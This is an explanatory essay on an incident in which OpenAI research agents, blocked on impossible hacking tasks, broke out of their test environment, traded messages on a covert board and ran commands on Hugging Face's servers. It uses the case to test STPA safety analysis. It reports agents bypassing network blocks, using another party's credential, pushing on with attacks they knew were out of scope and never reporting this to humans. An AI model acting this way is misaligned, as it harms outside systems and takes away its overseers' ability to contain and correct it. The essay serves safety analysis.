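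The number of agents on the message board is much better established than their reasons for being there, which are hard to infer from this material. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They couldn't run the research model themselves, and about 7% of the transcripts contained records falsified by agents, apparently as small tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI also set the period under review.

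### What they did when blocked

The comparison between possible and impossible tasks is the closest thing to an experiment in this incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. A task in that set was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). The agents had the same general aim whichever task they received, but many of the agents on the board had no legitimate way to reach it. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and hard tasks take longer, so difficulty and time are not separate causes here.

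Agents had switched routes in the same way in May, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. During training, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files, but it couldn't open them without internet access, so it tried to get online through the package service. Another needed a protein database file and left a note in the service asking whether any other agent had it.

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI staff closed routes that agents had used by removing a shared credential, blocking the vulnerable parts of the package service and limiting the requests that agents could make. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had found a new way to leave each other messages in the same service and another way to reach the internet.

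This looks like an attacker's response, but the new agents probably didn't know about the repairs. The agent that set up the main message board didn't even know about one that other agents had started a few hours earlier. But OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier channel was open, and the training had sometimes rewarded this sort of improvisation. So the model had learned to look for a way out, and it would have found another route whether or not anyone had closed the first.

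Some agents responded to a block by finding another route. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent from reaching the internet, and it then got through using the package service. Others gave up more easily. When Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, one decided the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover.

The agents also passed up some opportunities. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset but didn't send the message because another agent vetoed it as social engineering. A leading coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face after finding no connection to the test programs. Someone who wanted to damage the company would have had no reason to stop there. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

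These limits did not reliably stop the agents, which often recognised that the attack was out of scope. One acknowledged this in its reasoning, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found three to six in which an agent considered reporting the activity to a human, but none of those agents reported it.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to ordinary use. Wijk and colleagues think the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software it uses for customers. OpenAI changed both at once, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. But METR has documented dozens of similar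 incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The incident as an STPA table

The following table reconstructs an STPA that ignores intent, to see whether it could have warned OpenAI. Hindsight makes every row look more obvious than it would have been in June. The hazard is that an evaluation can affect computers outside its test environment.

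| Controller | Unsafe control action | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | Start a run while the package service gives agents a path to the internet | Runs resumed on July 7, and agents were online on July 8 |
| On-call staff | Do not stop a run whose agents are operating outside their test environment | On June 27, they advised that stopping wasn't necessary |
| Package service | Fetches outside material for a run that should have no internet access | Agents used it to reach the internet |
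| Agent | Sends commands to a computer outside the test | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers from July 11 |
| Response staff | Stop the runs only after agents have reached an outside system | They stopped them after an alert on July 19 |

None of these rows mentions a motive, and a badly written script could have caused several of the events. OpenAI already regarded unauthorised network traffic as a risk, so its engineers could have written most of the table in advance. They might also have noticed a gap in the feedback, which is the kind of problem STPA is good at finding. An internal team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't grasp its significance in early July.

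The message board itself would have been harder to find because, like the 4G connection on the autonomous boat, it controlled nothing in the intended design. An analyst who drew the data flows would have had a better chance of noticing that one run could leave traces for another.

Other facts about the incident, such as the number of agents involved, only make sense if the agents had goals. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out by accident. If they act independently, about two will succeed, and there is an 86% chance that at least one does. If the first to succeed shares the method with the others and they all have the same goal, hundreds may follow. An analyst who expected stray requests from faulty programs would have prepared for only about two agents getting out.

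An agent's goal also helps predict which target it will choose. The agent's row in the table covers any outside computer, from a weather service to a bank. A fault gives no reason to expect one of these over another, but an agent that needs information about a benchmark will look where people keep benchmark data. An engineer could have named Hugging Face by asking in advance what an agent with an impossible task might want. There was even a precedent in May, when an agent looking for the missing protein file searched the site with somebody else's exposed credential.

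OpenAI's *Path to Astra* now treats malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions as two pathways to harm that its safeguards must cover. After the incident, the company initially blocked all outgoing network traffic from these research environments and later removed the package service from them. These measures block the harmful effect whatever its cause, so they would also hinder a human intruder. A company can also reduce the pressure on its agents by giving them tasks they can solve. This measure would not stop an intruder, and nothing in the table above points to it.

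The missing row would be that evaluation staff assign a task the agent can't complete by permitted means while it has access to shared systems. With ordinary software, this would only waste some computing time, so an analyst would have no reason to list it. It becomes an unsafe control action only if the agent looks for another way to complete the task. The row still doesn't mention motive, but the analyst has to know how the agent behaves when blocked to see that the row belongs in the table. AISI is now adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, although some of its agents went out of bounds even on tasks that could be.
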